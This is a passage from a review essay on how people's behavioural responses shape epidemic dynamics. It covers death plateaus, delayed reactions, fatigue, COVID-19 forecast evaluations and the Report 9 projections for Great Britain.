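Here S and I are shares of the population and δ is the number of deaths per day. When δ reaches the critical level δ_c, people are careful enough to halve transmission. The exponent k sets how sharply they respond around that level.

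Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so R is

$$R = \frac{R_0}{1 + (\delta/\delta_c)^k}.$$

Deaths stay constant when R equals 1, which happens when the denominator equals R0. Solving for δ gives the plateau:

$$\delta = \delta_c\,(R_0 - 1)^{1/k}.$$

If deaths rise above this level, people become more careful, R falls below 1 and deaths come down again. If deaths fall below it, people relax and deaths go back up.

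In one of Weitz and colleagues' simulations, 10 million people face a disease with an R0 of 3 that kills 1 percent of those who catch it. With δ_c at 50 deaths a day and k = 2, the formula gives a plateau of 71 deaths a day, which corresponds to about 7,100 new infections a day. Immunity alone would stop the disease's growth once two-thirds of the population had caught it, which would take more than two and a half years at that rate. The plateau falls slowly because R0 in the formula has to be multiplied by the shrinking share of people who are still susceptible.

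The plateau in daily deaths depends little on R0. With k = 2, increasing R0 from 2.5 to 3.5 raises the plateau by 29 percent, from 61 deaths a day to 79. Without any response, the same increase would multiply new infections in the tenth period by 29, from about 9,500 to 276,000. A sharper response, meaning a higher k, narrows the range further: the same increase in R0 raises the plateau by 67 percent if k is 1 and by 14 percent if k is 4.

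A forecaster no longer needs a precise R0 but does need to know how many daily deaths people will tolerate, because the plateau is proportional to that number, δ_c. Weitz and colleagues had no direct measurement of δ_c and tried values from 5 to 500 deaths a day. For an R0 of 3 and k = 2, the formula then gives a plateau anywhere from 7 to 707 deaths a day, although at the upper end immunity would end the plateau within months.

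Real epidemics often plateaued. In several American states, daily deaths fell much more slowly after the first peak in 2020 than they had risen before it. Berestycki, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Plateaus, rebounds and the effects of individual behaviours in epidemics*, measured the virus in wastewater around the Thau lagoon in France for nine months. Concentrations levelled off on different dates in different places, but at the same level. The formula predicts this for places with similar values of R0 and δ_c, though Berestycki and colleagues explain it by differences between individuals and natural variation in their behaviour.

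### Reacting to counts and reacting to R

Deviations in case numbers shrink if people respond to case counts but persist if they respond only to R. Suppose R0 is 2.5, k is 1 and people respond at once to the number of new cases. If a large wedding pushes cases 10 percent above the plateau, they will be about 4 percent above it one period later and 1.5 percent the period after that. If people respond only to R, they bring growth back to zero but cases stay 10 percent higher.

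Such errors add up. Suppose random events raise or lower new infections by about 20 percent in every period. After 100 periods, an epidemic in which people respond only to R will typically have either about seven times as many new infections as expected or about a seventh as many. With the response to counts, the typical error stays below 25 percent however long the epidemic lasts.

Real populations seem to do both. Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2022), in *Current Implicit Policies May Not Eradicate COVID-19*, multiply R by a new factor ρ every week, as Krapivsky and Redner do every period. Their factor depends on the epidemic:

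$$\log \rho(t) = \beta_1 \log I(t) + \beta_2\left[\log I(t) - \log I(t-1) - \log R_0\right] + \beta_3.$$

The first term is the reaction to weekly cases, I, and the second is the reaction to their growth. When Jadbabaie and colleagues fitted the equation to American states, both β₁ and β₂ were typically negative, meaning people cut their contacts both when cases were high and when cases were rising fast.

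Cases are steady when I does not change and ρ is 1, which gives

$$\log I = \frac{\beta_2 \log R_0 - \beta_3}{\beta_1}.$$

If β₁ is zero, people ignore the number of cases, and cases have no steady level to return to. Across the states, the steady levels from this formula had a correlation of 0.56 with actual average weekly cases per person. This is modest support for the formula, since both figures come from much the same case data.

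Reacting to growth also helps, because without that reaction (β₂ = 0) the equations produce larger and larger waves. People keep cutting their contacts as long as cases are above the steady level, so R is at its lowest just as cases return to that level, and cases then fall far below it. People who also react to growth start cutting contacts earlier and can relax before cases have fallen too far.

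### Delay and the timing of waves

A delayed response can have the same effect as ignoring growth. Suppose R0 is 2.5, k is 2 and people halve transmission at 100 cases per period, which gives a plateau of 122 cases. If people respond to current cases, the epidemic settles at that plateau. If they respond to cases from one period earlier, even a small disturbance grows until cases swing between about 35 and 265, with a peak every six periods.

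With the gentler response of k = 1, waves die out when the delay is one period and persist only when the delay reaches three periods. A sharp response therefore makes the average level less sensitive to R0 but makes waves more likely. The on-off thresholds of the *Bundesnotbremse* are an extreme example. Weitz and colleagues found the same effect of delay when they added a hospital stay before death, with larger waves as the average stay increased from 7 to 28 days.

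The sharp response in this example is an overreaction, meaning that more cases now lead to fewer new cases in the next period. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (Dasaratha, 2022) shows that this can happen when people weigh the benefits of going out against the risk of infection. Near the peak of a severe epidemic, a rise in the number of infected people can frighten others so much that the rate of new infections falls. In a rough calibration to COVID-19, this happened with an R0 of 7 but not with 2.5, so overreaction may have been uncommon with the original strain.

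After a disturbance, cases in such a cycle return to their usual range, but the peaks stay shifted in time. If a public holiday brings one wave forward by a week, later waves also tend to come about a week early, and further disturbances add to the shift. The dates of the waves therefore drift, much as the number of infections drifts when people respond only to R.

Seasonal changes in transmission can make waves recur at regular times of year or make them even less regular. In *Societal self-regulation induces complex infection dynamics and chaos*, Wagner, Bauer and colleagues (2023) combine a delayed response with transmission that rises and falls by 25 percent over the year. In their main example, R0 is 5, immunity lasts 100 days on average and people react mostly to infections from about 30 days earlier. There are two waves a year if caution can cut transmission by at most 85 percent,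 but the waves become chaotic if the maximum is 83.5 percent, meaning that tiny differences in the starting conditions eventually lead to very different epidemics.

No survey could measure people's maximum caution to within 1.5 percentage points, so a forecaster could not tell which of these patterns to expect. Wagner and colleagues also found cases in which the same response led to either of two lasting patterns, depending on how the epidemic began. One pattern could have up to 50 percent more infections than the other. But small differences take about 1.6 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so this chaos would not spoil a forecast for the next month.

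Wagner and colleagues argue that societies may be drawn towards this unpredictable region, because infections fall steeply once caution is just strong enough to break a wave, while further caution is burdensome and prevents few more. This argument relies on very simple assumptions about the harm done by infections and by caution, such as that every infection does the same harm even when hospitals are full.

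### Fatigue

The plateau also rises if people get used to the deaths, which increases δ_c in the formula. If they come to tolerate twice as many deaths, the plateau doubles, even though the virus has not changed.

Weitz and colleagues looked for the response in data on deaths and mobility from 17 American states in spring 2020. If people respond only to recent deaths, they should move around least when deaths peak. But in most states, mobility began to increase before deaths peaked. New York and Washington were the main exceptions.

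They then added fatigue to the model, so that mobility returns to normal as total deaths accumulate. The result depends on how risky each contact remains. If people go out again without precautions, infections rise until immunity stops them. If they go out but wear masks and keep their distance, infections can peak once and then decline. Mobility recovers in both cases, so forecasters can't reliably predict deaths from it unless they also know what precautions people take when they meet. At the time, most of the states resembled the second case.

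Surveys and other mobility data also point to fatigue. Urmi, Pant and their colleagues found that Americans' adherence to advice to avoid contact was highest early in the pandemic and then declined at a roughly steady rate, but rose again whenever many people were dying. *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) reproduces mobility in several European countries during 2020 by giving the same number of cases less weight as time passes. An SIR model that includes this fading response can produce several waves.

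A forecaster could model a steady decline in caution, but would have to estimate its speed while the epidemic was under way. An error in that estimate would have little effect on next week's forecast but a large effect on next winter's.

### Why R stays near 1

Waves can also arise without a delay, as in Manrubia and Zanette's model of individual risk-taking. People regain confidence slowly, so they stay cautious for a while after the danger has fallen, and a new wave begins once their caution fades. Each wave is smaller than the last and follows a longer gap. The first wave mostly infects people willing to take risks, and later waves reach more cautious people.

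The average R varied widely among simulations with a single wave but was always close to 1 in those with many waves. Manrubia and Zanette conclude that uncoordinated individual decisions alone could explain why R stayed near 1 in many countries during COVID-19.

This is possible, but an R near 1 is weak evidence for any one explanation. In any long epidemic that neither explodes nor disappears, R has to average about 1. Even if cases increase tenfold over 50 periods, the average growth factor is only 1.047 per period. Krapivsky and Redner's model also keeps R near 1, although people in it ignore the number of cases. A researcher would have to check whether R falls when cases are high to tell the two kinds of response apart.

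### Waves without a response to the epidemic

Infections can level off and rise again even if nobody follows the news. *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves, plateaus* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each person's social activity varies at random. Someone may see many friends one month and few the next, returning to their usual level over about 30 days. The virus first infects people who happen to be very active, who are more likely both to catch it and to pass it on. Once many of them are immune, R falls below 1 and the wave ends, although most of the population is still susceptible.

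Tkachenko and colleagues call this state transient collective immunity. It fades as people who had been staying at home become more active, and the epidemic then settles into a long plateau or returns in a second wave.

The randomness in this model does not make the epidemic unpredictable, because individual changes largely cancel out in a big population. Simulations with a million people closely followed three equations with no random terms. In Krapivsky and Redner's model, by contrast, each random factor changes the behaviour of the whole society, so the effects do not cancel out.

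Epidemics in this model converge even if they begin differently. In one example, restrictions cut R0 from 2 to 1 for 15 days from day 27. In another, they made the same cut for 45 days from day 37. The first policy lowered the initial peak, while the second left it unchanged and led to a sizeable second wave. Both epidemics later followed the same path. A forecaster who knew the parameters could therefore predict the long-term course better than the next peak, because that peak depends on the dates of the restrictions.

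Tkachenko and colleagues tested the idea on the winter wave of 2020–2021 in the United States. Mobility changed little between mid-July and mid-February, but the wave still peaked and declined. They attribute its start to the season and its end to transient collective immunity. Using data up to mid-November, their model projected the Midwest wave well, while an SIR model predicted a peak almost three times too high and about a month late. But mobility data do not cover mask-wearing or ventilation, so some of the decline may have come from caution.

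### Dating the turning point

Even when restrictions are already in force, early data may not reveal whether they are strong enough. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. In the long run, confinement reduces R from R0 to

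$$R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If this is below 1, cases peak and decline. If it is above 1, growth slows, then continues at the lower rate until people run out of susceptible contacts. The curve of cases bends either way, so a bend does not show that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, just over two weeks after the lockdown began. The model matched the past well, but its 95 percent range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures would produce a peak. Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day, and active cases peaked around 18 April.

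The 26 percent was a projection under the measures in force until 29 March, so the peak does not show that it was wrong. Castro and colleagues think the stricter measures may have contributed to the peak. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

Better data would help only up to a point. Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to error-free data from a simulated epidemic that confinement could not stop. Its doubling time lengthened from under two days to about a month. The fit still gave confinement a 3 percent chance of success, and the range of possible futures widened quickly. With both the real and the simulated data, adding observations sometimes increased the uncertainty.

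In a commentary for APS Physics, Manrubia, who worked on both this study and the model of risk-taking, writes that researchers might fix some problems, such as inaccurate data, but cannot fix sensitivity to small changes in parameters. She concludes that this sensitivity limits forecasts to the near future, and names people's reactions as another major unknown.

Castro and colleagues say that nobody can forecast the turning point precisely while an epidemic is still growing. Their regional results suggest a more limited conclusion, since the forecasts were most uncertain where R was close to the threshold of 1. People's responses tend to bring R close to 1, where a small change in behaviour determines whether cases rise or fall. A prompt response can therefore make the level of an epidemic easier to predict but its turning points harder to date.

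### Two errors from leaving the response out

The early growth of an epidemic is a poor predictor of its final size if people change their behaviour later. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz, in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, compared an SIR model with versions in which people reduce their contacts as current or total cases rise. Cases grew at almost the same speed at first, but far fewer people were eventually infected when people reduced their contacts. Eksin and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with this response and repeatedly updated the ordinary SIR model with new data, but its predictions remained poor. The models that included the response also made errors early on, but their predictions improved.

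In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to the first COVID-19 wave in 20 American locations, from March to July 2020. One model assumed fixed behaviour, and the other three let behaviour respond to deaths. The fixed-behaviour model gave a lower R0 than the others in all 20 locations, yet it predicted more infections in total. These two errors seem to contradict each other because a lower R0 would normally mean fewer infections.

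Both errors arise because the model uses one number, R0, to fit both the early growth and the final size. Suppose R0 is 3, but people become so careful that the epidemic ends after 5 percent of them have caught the disease. A fixed-behaviour model with an R0 of 3 matches the early growth but predicts that 94 percent will catch it. To get a final size of 5 percent, the model needs an R0 of about 1.03, at which cases grow by only 3 percent per period. The R0 that best fits the whole curve lies between these two values. An R0 of 1.5, for example, is half the true value, but the model still predicts that 58 percent of people will catch the disease.

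Pant and colleagues confirmed the two errors with artificial epidemics in which they knew the true values. They also proved that, for any given R0, a fixed-behaviour model predicts more infections than a model in which deaths reduce transmission. The proof does not cover the case where the fixed-behaviour model also has a lower R0, so the evidence that both errors occur together comes from the fits and the artificial epidemics.

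The results from the 20 locations are less conclusive about the real size of the error. The models with a response fitted better in at least 18 locations, but nobody knows the true R0 in any of them. The data also end in July 2020, before later waves infected many more people, so a smaller projection of the first wave was not necessarily a better forecast of the whole pandemic.

Other studies find the same bias in R0, but the predicted epidemic size can be too low instead of too high. In *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015), a model with fixed contact rates gave an R0 of 1.03 for a simulated epidemic in which the true value was 1.2. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) fitted models to simulated epidemics that rose briefly and then declined for a long time. The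 models without a response averaged over both phases and put R0 at about 1. An outbreak soon dies out at that value, so these models predicted fewer than ten infections on average. The predicted total is therefore too high when the fitted R0 is a compromise, but can be far too low when a long decline pulls the estimate down to 1.

### Telling caution from immunity and season

There is fairly broad evidence that people respond to epidemics. In *Evidence for Behavioral Autorepression in Covid-19 Epidemiological Dynamics*, Lewis, Pablo and colleagues (2024) analysed the early pandemic in 96 countries, 50 American states and 562 counties. They found signs of a response in the relation between mobility and deaths, the size of fluctuations and the shape of infection waves. They also report that models had to include this response to forecast deaths accurately.

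Counterintuitively, low mobility occurred together with high deaths. People's response to the epidemic can produce this pattern, because they stay at home when many are dying. An analyst who ignored this could conclude that staying at home did not help. The early period is a good time to look for a response, since few people were immune yet.

Later in an epidemic, the same case curve can have several explanations. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and cases have just peaked, so R is 1. Perhaps 60 percent of people are immune, or perhaps nobody is and people have cut transmission by 60 percent. Or perhaps 25 percent are immune, warm weather has cut transmission by a fifth and caution has cut it by another third, since 2.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 2/3 = 1. The forecasts differ. Under the first explanation, cases will keep falling even if everyone goes back to normal. Under the second, they will rise as soon as people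 relax, and under the third, they may also rise when the weather turns cold.

Weitz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but warn that analysts who leave behaviour out will credit the whole decline to something else, such as government restrictions. They recommend measuring behaviour directly and combining the measurements with data on the disease. Antibody tests can also show how many people have had the disease, but not exactly how much this slows its spread. If 20 percent of people are immune and everyone is equally active, R falls by 20 percent. In Tkachenko and colleagues' model, where the most active people tend to catch the virus first, lasting differences between people would by themselves lower R by about 32 percent.

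## How COVID-19 forecasts performed with and without modelled behaviour

Models that include people's responses can reproduce past waves, but so can many models that don't. Forecasting is a harder test because the forecasts are made before anyone knows the outcome. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It collected and archived forecasts from dozens of teams every week, so researchers could later compare them with the reported figures.

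### How researchers score a forecast

Teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers. A 95 percent prediction interval is a range that should contain the eventual figure 95 percent of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that did contain it. If a team's 95 percent intervals have a coverage of 60 percent, the team was overconfident.

Coverage alone is a poor measure, because a forecaster can raise it by publishing uselessly wide intervals. Researchers therefore also use a score that penalises both width and misses, with lower scores being better. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50 percent interval from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The score is 20 for the width of the interval plus four times the 10 by which it missed, or 60. An interval from 20 to 80 would have contained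 the outcome but would also have scored 60, for its width alone. For a 95 percent interval, the penalty is 40 times the size of the miss, since misses should be rare.

Large outbreaks produce large forecast errors, so researchers compare each model with a naive baseline, which predicts that each of the next four weeks will bring as many cases or deaths as the most recent week did. The baseline's intervals are based on the size of past weekly changes. A relative score below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

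### Forecasts of cases and deaths

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021, for one to four weeks ahead. About 9.4 million were for individual counties, so the total reflects the number of US counties more than the number of independent tests.

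The forecasts' 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the reported case counts during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, this happened even with one-week-ahead forecasts from the Hub's ensemble, which took the median of all the teams' forecasts and was usually among the most reliable. For the last case forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, the reported counts fell outside the ensemble's intervals in most places at every horizon.

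Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline at state level, although Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most forecasts did. The baseline outscored most models even when cases were rising or falling fast. It wrongly predicted no change, but its prediction intervals were wide enough to limit the penalty.

Forecasts of deaths were better. Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models over 79 weeks up to October 2021, and 18 of them beat the baseline. The ensemble's error was 39 percent lower than the baseline's. Its 95 percent intervals contained the observed number of deaths 90 percent of the time, but less than 80 percent of the time in some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida.

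Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because cases give advance warning of them, and 24 of the 28 models used case counts. Case forecasters had no comparable early signal, so they had to predict infections that had not yet happened and that depended on what people did next. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the evaluation of deaths ended before Omicron arrived.

Even for deaths, errors were about 76 percent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers ten weeks in late 2020, when both countries were tightening restrictions. Its evaluation focuses on one- and two-week forecasts because changes in restrictions affect these less. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* argues that a model's parameters can reasonably be held fixed for about a week,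 but not for four weeks or more.

The Forecast Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most teams submitted projections, which depended on assumptions about future policy and behaviour and scored worse when those assumptions failed. Only 7 of the 28 models of deaths and 3 of the 26 models in the study of cases explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Assuming some change in behaviour did not guarantee accuracy. The three case models that did so were CU-select, DELPHI and SuEIR. The same teams' death forecasts had relative scores of 0.92, 0.99 and 1.37, compared with 0.61 for the ensemble. A forecaster who assumes that people will relax next month can be wrong. A model with endogenous behaviour instead calculates the change in behaviour from the epidemic's course.

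Few researchers have tested forecasts from models that include behaviour. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* cites a 2025 review by Lee and colleagues of 276 studies that modelled COVID-19 interventions. Only 38 percent of those studies tried to include human behaviour, often through a single factor such as mobility. Hamilton and colleagues' 2024 review covered studies that modelled behaviour as endogenous, and only a quarter of them tested their forecasts.

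### Which models did better over longer horizons

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, asked what the more accurate models had in common. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models in the Hub's archive, made up to 20 weeks ahead between April 2020 and March 2021. They compared models' errors for the same place, date and horizon, so that no model gained from forecasting easier targets. On average, accuracy worsened by 8 percent with each additional week ahead.

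Curve-fitting and machine-learning models forecast the next few weeks better than most SEIR-type models, but did worse beyond four or five weeks. A flexible curve can follow recent data closely, but it doesn't represent what would make the trend change, such as a shortage of susceptible people. SEIR-type models that reset their estimates of current infections to match the latest data before each forecast did best at both short and long horizons. Without this step, a model starts its forecast with all the errors it has accumulated since the epidemic began.

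The evidence on behaviour from this comparison is weaker. Rahmandad and colleagues identified behaviour as a third useful feature by reading the descriptions of the more accurate models. The only model they found that calculated future restrictions from the epidemic itself came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose early bell curve had underestimated deaths in several places. The later version assumed that a state would impose restrictions when projected deaths reached 8 per million people per day, or 80 a day in a state of 10 million. The modellers used this on-threshold to predict what governments would do.

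That model was among the most accurate over long horizons. But in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, the institute's 95 percent intervals contained the actual outcome only 59 percent of the time for the first four weeks. Rahmandad and colleagues scored only single-number forecasts, so their ranking does not show whether a model's uncertainty estimates were reliable.

This comparison is observational, so it cannot establish that a feature made forecasts more accurate. Teams that reset their models may also have been more skilled in other ways. The half-million forecasts come from only 61 models and one pandemic, in which neighbouring states often had waves at the same time. A model that happened to predict the autumn peak of 2020 correctly would have scored well in dozens of states.

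Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model of their own, SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. Its transmission rate is

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0\,w}{(1+\alpha f')^{\gamma}},$$

where w is the effect of the weather and f′ is the risk of death as people perceive it, which follows actual deaths with a delay. The parameters α and γ set how strongly people respond. The delay can be shorter when deaths rise than when they fall, because people may take precautions faster than they give them up.

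SEIRb was fitted to the data available on each of 46 dates and used to forecast deaths in 53 states and territories. It was the second most accurate model beyond five weeks and beat the median of all the models. Without the behavioural response, it did worse than that median and most individual models. Removing the reset made forecasts worse up to about eight weeks ahead, while removing the weather mattered more at longer horizons. Neither change reduced accuracy as much as removing behaviour.

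This comparison is better evidence than the archive provides, because everything else in the model stayed the same. But the version without behaviour was a weak baseline. Only immunity and the weather could change its transmission rate, so it could hardly account for several waves in one year. Most real forecasters at least update R as new data arrive, even if they have no theory of behaviour. Rahmandad and colleagues also designed SEIRb after seeing how the pandemic had unfolded, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them.

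Their results also suggest why the naive baseline is hard to beat. People's responses tend to keep R near 1, and when R is 1, new infections stay level, as the baseline predicts. The best models beat a constant forecast at every horizon up to 20 weeks, but their advantage stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

### Compliance as a game

The behaviour-coupled SEIR model of 2026 treats precautions as a choice with costs and benefits. A share x of the population complies with advice on social distancing, which reduces the transmission rate to

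$$\beta(t) = \beta_0(t)(1-x).$$

The share changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(u_C - u_D),$$

where u_C is the payoff from complying and u_D the payoff from ignoring the advice. Compliance spreads while it pays better, and it spreads fastest when about half the population already complies. Both payoffs depend on how many other people comply and how many are infected. When nobody is infected, ignoring the advice always pays better. As infections rise, the payoffs move towards a second set of values, which they reach when 5 percent of the population is infected.

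The researchers could not observe these payoffs, so they estimated four differences between them from hospital admissions in Texas, Arizona, California and Colorado during the first year of the pandemic. They fitted the model to 120 days of data and forecast the next 60 and 90 days. For comparison, they ran a seasonal SEIR model with the same disease parameters but no compliance. The table gives the typical error in the number of people infected at one time, per 10,000 residents.

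| State | Days ahead | Error without behaviour | Error with behaviour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 60 | 14.8 | 9.8 | −34% |
| Texas | 90 | 24.4 | 12.2 | −50% |
| Arizona | 60 | 11.6 | 5.1 | −56% |
| Arizona | 90 | 26.7 | 15.6 | −42% |
| California | 60 | 7.5 | 3.9 | −47% |
| California | 90 | 16.3 | 11.2 | −31% |
| Colorado | 60 | 2.8 | 2.7 | −5% |
| Colorado | 90 | 4.0 | 4.3 | +6% |

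In Texas, Arizona and California, the seasonal model predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave. The behavioural model could produce that wave because compliance fell when infections fell. In Colorado, the seasonal model produced another wave on its own, so including compliance made almost no difference. The behavioural model still underestimated California's winter peak.

The gains are large, but the table uses only one starting date for each state. The behavioural model also had four parameters fitted to local data, while the seasonal model took all of its parameters from the literature or the researchers' assumptions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the fitting, whether or not the theory of compliance is right.

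The test was also retrospective. The researchers chose when transmission would peak in each state, from 20 December in Colorado to 20 February in Texas and Arizona, and used estimates of the disease, some of which were not available in 2020. They estimated infections by shifting hospital admissions back nine days, so a forecaster working at the time would have had to wait nine days after the fitting period ended for the data needed to estimate infections on its last day.

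The model also does not represent government orders separately. If a state closes its bars and infections fall, the change can only appear in the model as more people choosing to comply. The model could therefore forecast well while people and governments kept reacting as before, but it could not predict the effect of a closure a governor had just announced.

### Different rules that fit the same past

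Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three ways of including behaviour in an SEIR model. The first takes changes in contact from Google's mobility data. The second moves people into a more cautious group as daily deaths rise, and lets them leave it again. In the third, transmission falls directly in response to the latest deaths and total deaths so far.

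The models were tested on the first wave in nine places, including London, Jakarta, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. Each week they were fitted to the deaths up to that point and used to forecast the next four weeks. The version with a cautious group had a median error of 0.64 times the baseline's, compared with 0.67 for the version with mobility data and 0.83 for the version that responds directly to deaths.

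Mobility data helped less than one might expect, partly because forecasters don't know future mobility. Gozzi and colleagues had to assume that it would stay at its level in the last observed week. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people also stayed at home early in 2020, before the epidemic had grown much. The mobility model therefore put R below 1 in March or April, even though cases and deaths went on to rise.

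None of the three versions was best everywhere. All three generally beat simple growth curves, but Gozzi and colleagues did not test them against an SEIR model with fixed behaviour. The study therefore supports a more modest conclusion than that of Northeastern University (2025), where Vespignani works, which reported that the researchers had solved the problem of putting behaviour into models.

The three models also differed in their estimates of the disease's R0. Pant and colleagues found that fixed-behaviour models give biased estimates of R0, but including behaviour does not determine its value either. In Santiago, the mobility model put R0 at 4.20 and the model with a cautious group put it at 1.87, although both fitted the deaths with almost the same average error. If everyone returned to normal, infections would keep growing until 76 percent of people were immune with an R0 of 4.20,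 or 47 percent with an R0 of 1.87.

Neither model's uncertainty range reflected this disagreement. The 90 percent range for R0 was 3.96 to 4.42 in one model and 1.69 to 2.04 in the other. Gozzi and colleagues found no sign that the data were too sparse to determine each model's parameters. But these narrow ranges are valid only if the model describes behaviour correctly, so a forecaster who had used only one model would have been far too confident.

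Two rules for how people respond to deaths can give similar results for past weeks but different forecasts. Suppose weekly deaths rise from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. Under the first rule, people multiply their contacts by 1/(1 + D/80), where D is the latest weekly deaths. Under the second, they multiply them by 1/(1 + C/160), where C is total deaths so far. While deaths double every week, the total is close to twice the latest figure, so the rules predict almost the same behaviour. By the fourth week, contacts have fallen to 50 percent of normal under the first rule and 52 percent under the second.

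Suppose a lockdown then brings weekly deaths down to 20, by which time 400 people have died. When the lockdown ends, people who respond to the latest weekly deaths return to 80 percent of their normal contacts, while people who respond to total deaths stay at 29 percent. If R0 is 2.5 and few people are immune, R is 2.0 under the first rule and 0.7 under the second. The first rule therefore predicts a new wave, while the second predicts that the epidemic will keep shrinking, even though the two would be hard to distinguish using data from the first four weeks.

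More data improve estimates of behavioural parameters, especially data from a period when deaths fall. *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* reports simulations in which these estimates were biased early in a pandemic. But waiting for better estimates assumes that people keep responding to the epidemic by the same rule. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* finds that people's sensitivity to the state of the epidemic changes with total deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue. The compliance model's estimated payoffs for Texas also changed, implying growing waves after 90 days of data and shrinking waves after 120.

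A forecast can be accurate even when its estimates of behaviour are poor. The compliance model was also tested on artificial epidemics with known payoffs. In epidemics with a single large peak, its estimates of the payoffs were badly wrong but its forecasts were accurate, probably because compliance soon collapsed and the payoffs then had little effect. In epidemics close to the boundary between shrinking and growing waves, the estimates were nearly right, but the median forecast could still miss the peaks.

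Forecasters can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong rule by combining several. Gozzi and colleagues found that an average of their three models usually beat each model alone. An average can still fail if all the models share an error, such as the assumption that people's sensitivity to deaths will not change.

### Reporting, season and variants

Forecasts can be poor for reasons other than overlooked behaviour, such as irregular reporting. States revised their counts and sometimes published a backlog of cases on a single day. Lopez and colleagues removed the weeks with revised figures and, in a separate test, those with unusual figures, but their results hardly changed. Backlogs are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though this does not rule out gradual changes in testing. As people switched to home tests, for example, official counts could miss more infections without any week looking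 unusual.

Season is another possible cause. The winter wave of 2020 began before Delta or Omicron, so neither variant can explain why forecasts missed it. Colder weather could have increased transmission directly, but it also sends people indoors, and holidays bring families together. Some of what modellers call a seasonal effect is therefore behaviour, but unlike a response to the epidemic, it follows a calendar that forecasters know in advance. White and León's finding that forecasts were generally more accurate for more regular series fits this explanation, but a steady response to infections can also produce regular waves.

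Lopez and colleagues found that teams generally predicted too few cases during a rise and too many during a decline. Forecasters who overlook growing caution should instead predict too many during a rise. The low forecasts could come from overlooking people's return to normal life, but overlooking the season or a new variant would have the same effect. The low forecasts are even harder to attribute to the public's reaction to them, unless reassuring forecasts made people careless. Overlooked caution fits the high forecasts during declines better, and it may also explain why teams often predicted further growth when cases were about to peak.

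Gozzi and colleagues also warn that the effects of a more transmissible variant or a reporting error may appear in a behavioural model as a change in behaviour. If Delta pushes R up while people behave as before, a model without variants may show them as less careful. Its forecast would then have them becoming cautious again and bringing R back down, although their existing caution might no longer be enough.

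The studies that found a benefit from modelling behaviour avoided most of this problem by using early data. Gozzi and colleagues studied the first wave, and the compliance model used the first 12 months. Rahmandad and colleagues stopped collecting forecasts in March 2021 because Delta, Omicron and mass vaccination later changed the epidemic's course. Two of the three growth phases in which case forecasts failed worst came later. A behavioural model might have helped with the relaxation that preceded Delta, but no rule fitted to earlier deaths could have predicted when Omicron would appear.

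## Judging a projection after restrictions have followed it

Researchers score a forecast by comparing it with what happened. A projection is harder to score because the conditions it assumes may never occur, sometimes because of the projection itself. The best-known example is Report 9, which Ferguson and colleagues published on 16 March 2020. The British government changed its policy the same day.

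### The death tolls in Report 9

Ferguson and colleagues projected deaths in Great Britain under three kinds of response. The table gives their figures for an R0 of 2.4.

| Response | Conditions | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | No control measures, and nobody becomes more careful | 510,000 |
| Mitigation | For about three months, people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine and people over 70 reduce their contacts | About 250,000 |
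| Suppression | Isolation and quarantine continue for two years, and the whole population keeps its distance and schools close whenever intensive-care cases pass a threshold | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The range for suppression comes from varying the threshold for starting restrictions between 60 and 400 intensive-care cases a week. Critics usually quote a single figure of 20,000, which is within the range but is not a main result.

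Ferguson and colleagues called the first set of conditions unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even without orders. White quotes Ferguson's later admission that 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen". That figure also left out deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals, so it was not a worst case. The mitigation figure was based on the assumption that every patient would receive treatment, although demand for intensive-care beds in the same simulation was eight times the country's surge capacity.

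According to *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021), the British government dropped its mitigation strategy immediately after Report 9 came out and introduced almost all the recommended measures within days. But it never adopted the rule for reintroducing them automatically. In autumn 2020 it refused a short lockdown that SAGE, its scientific committee, was urging with growing insistence.

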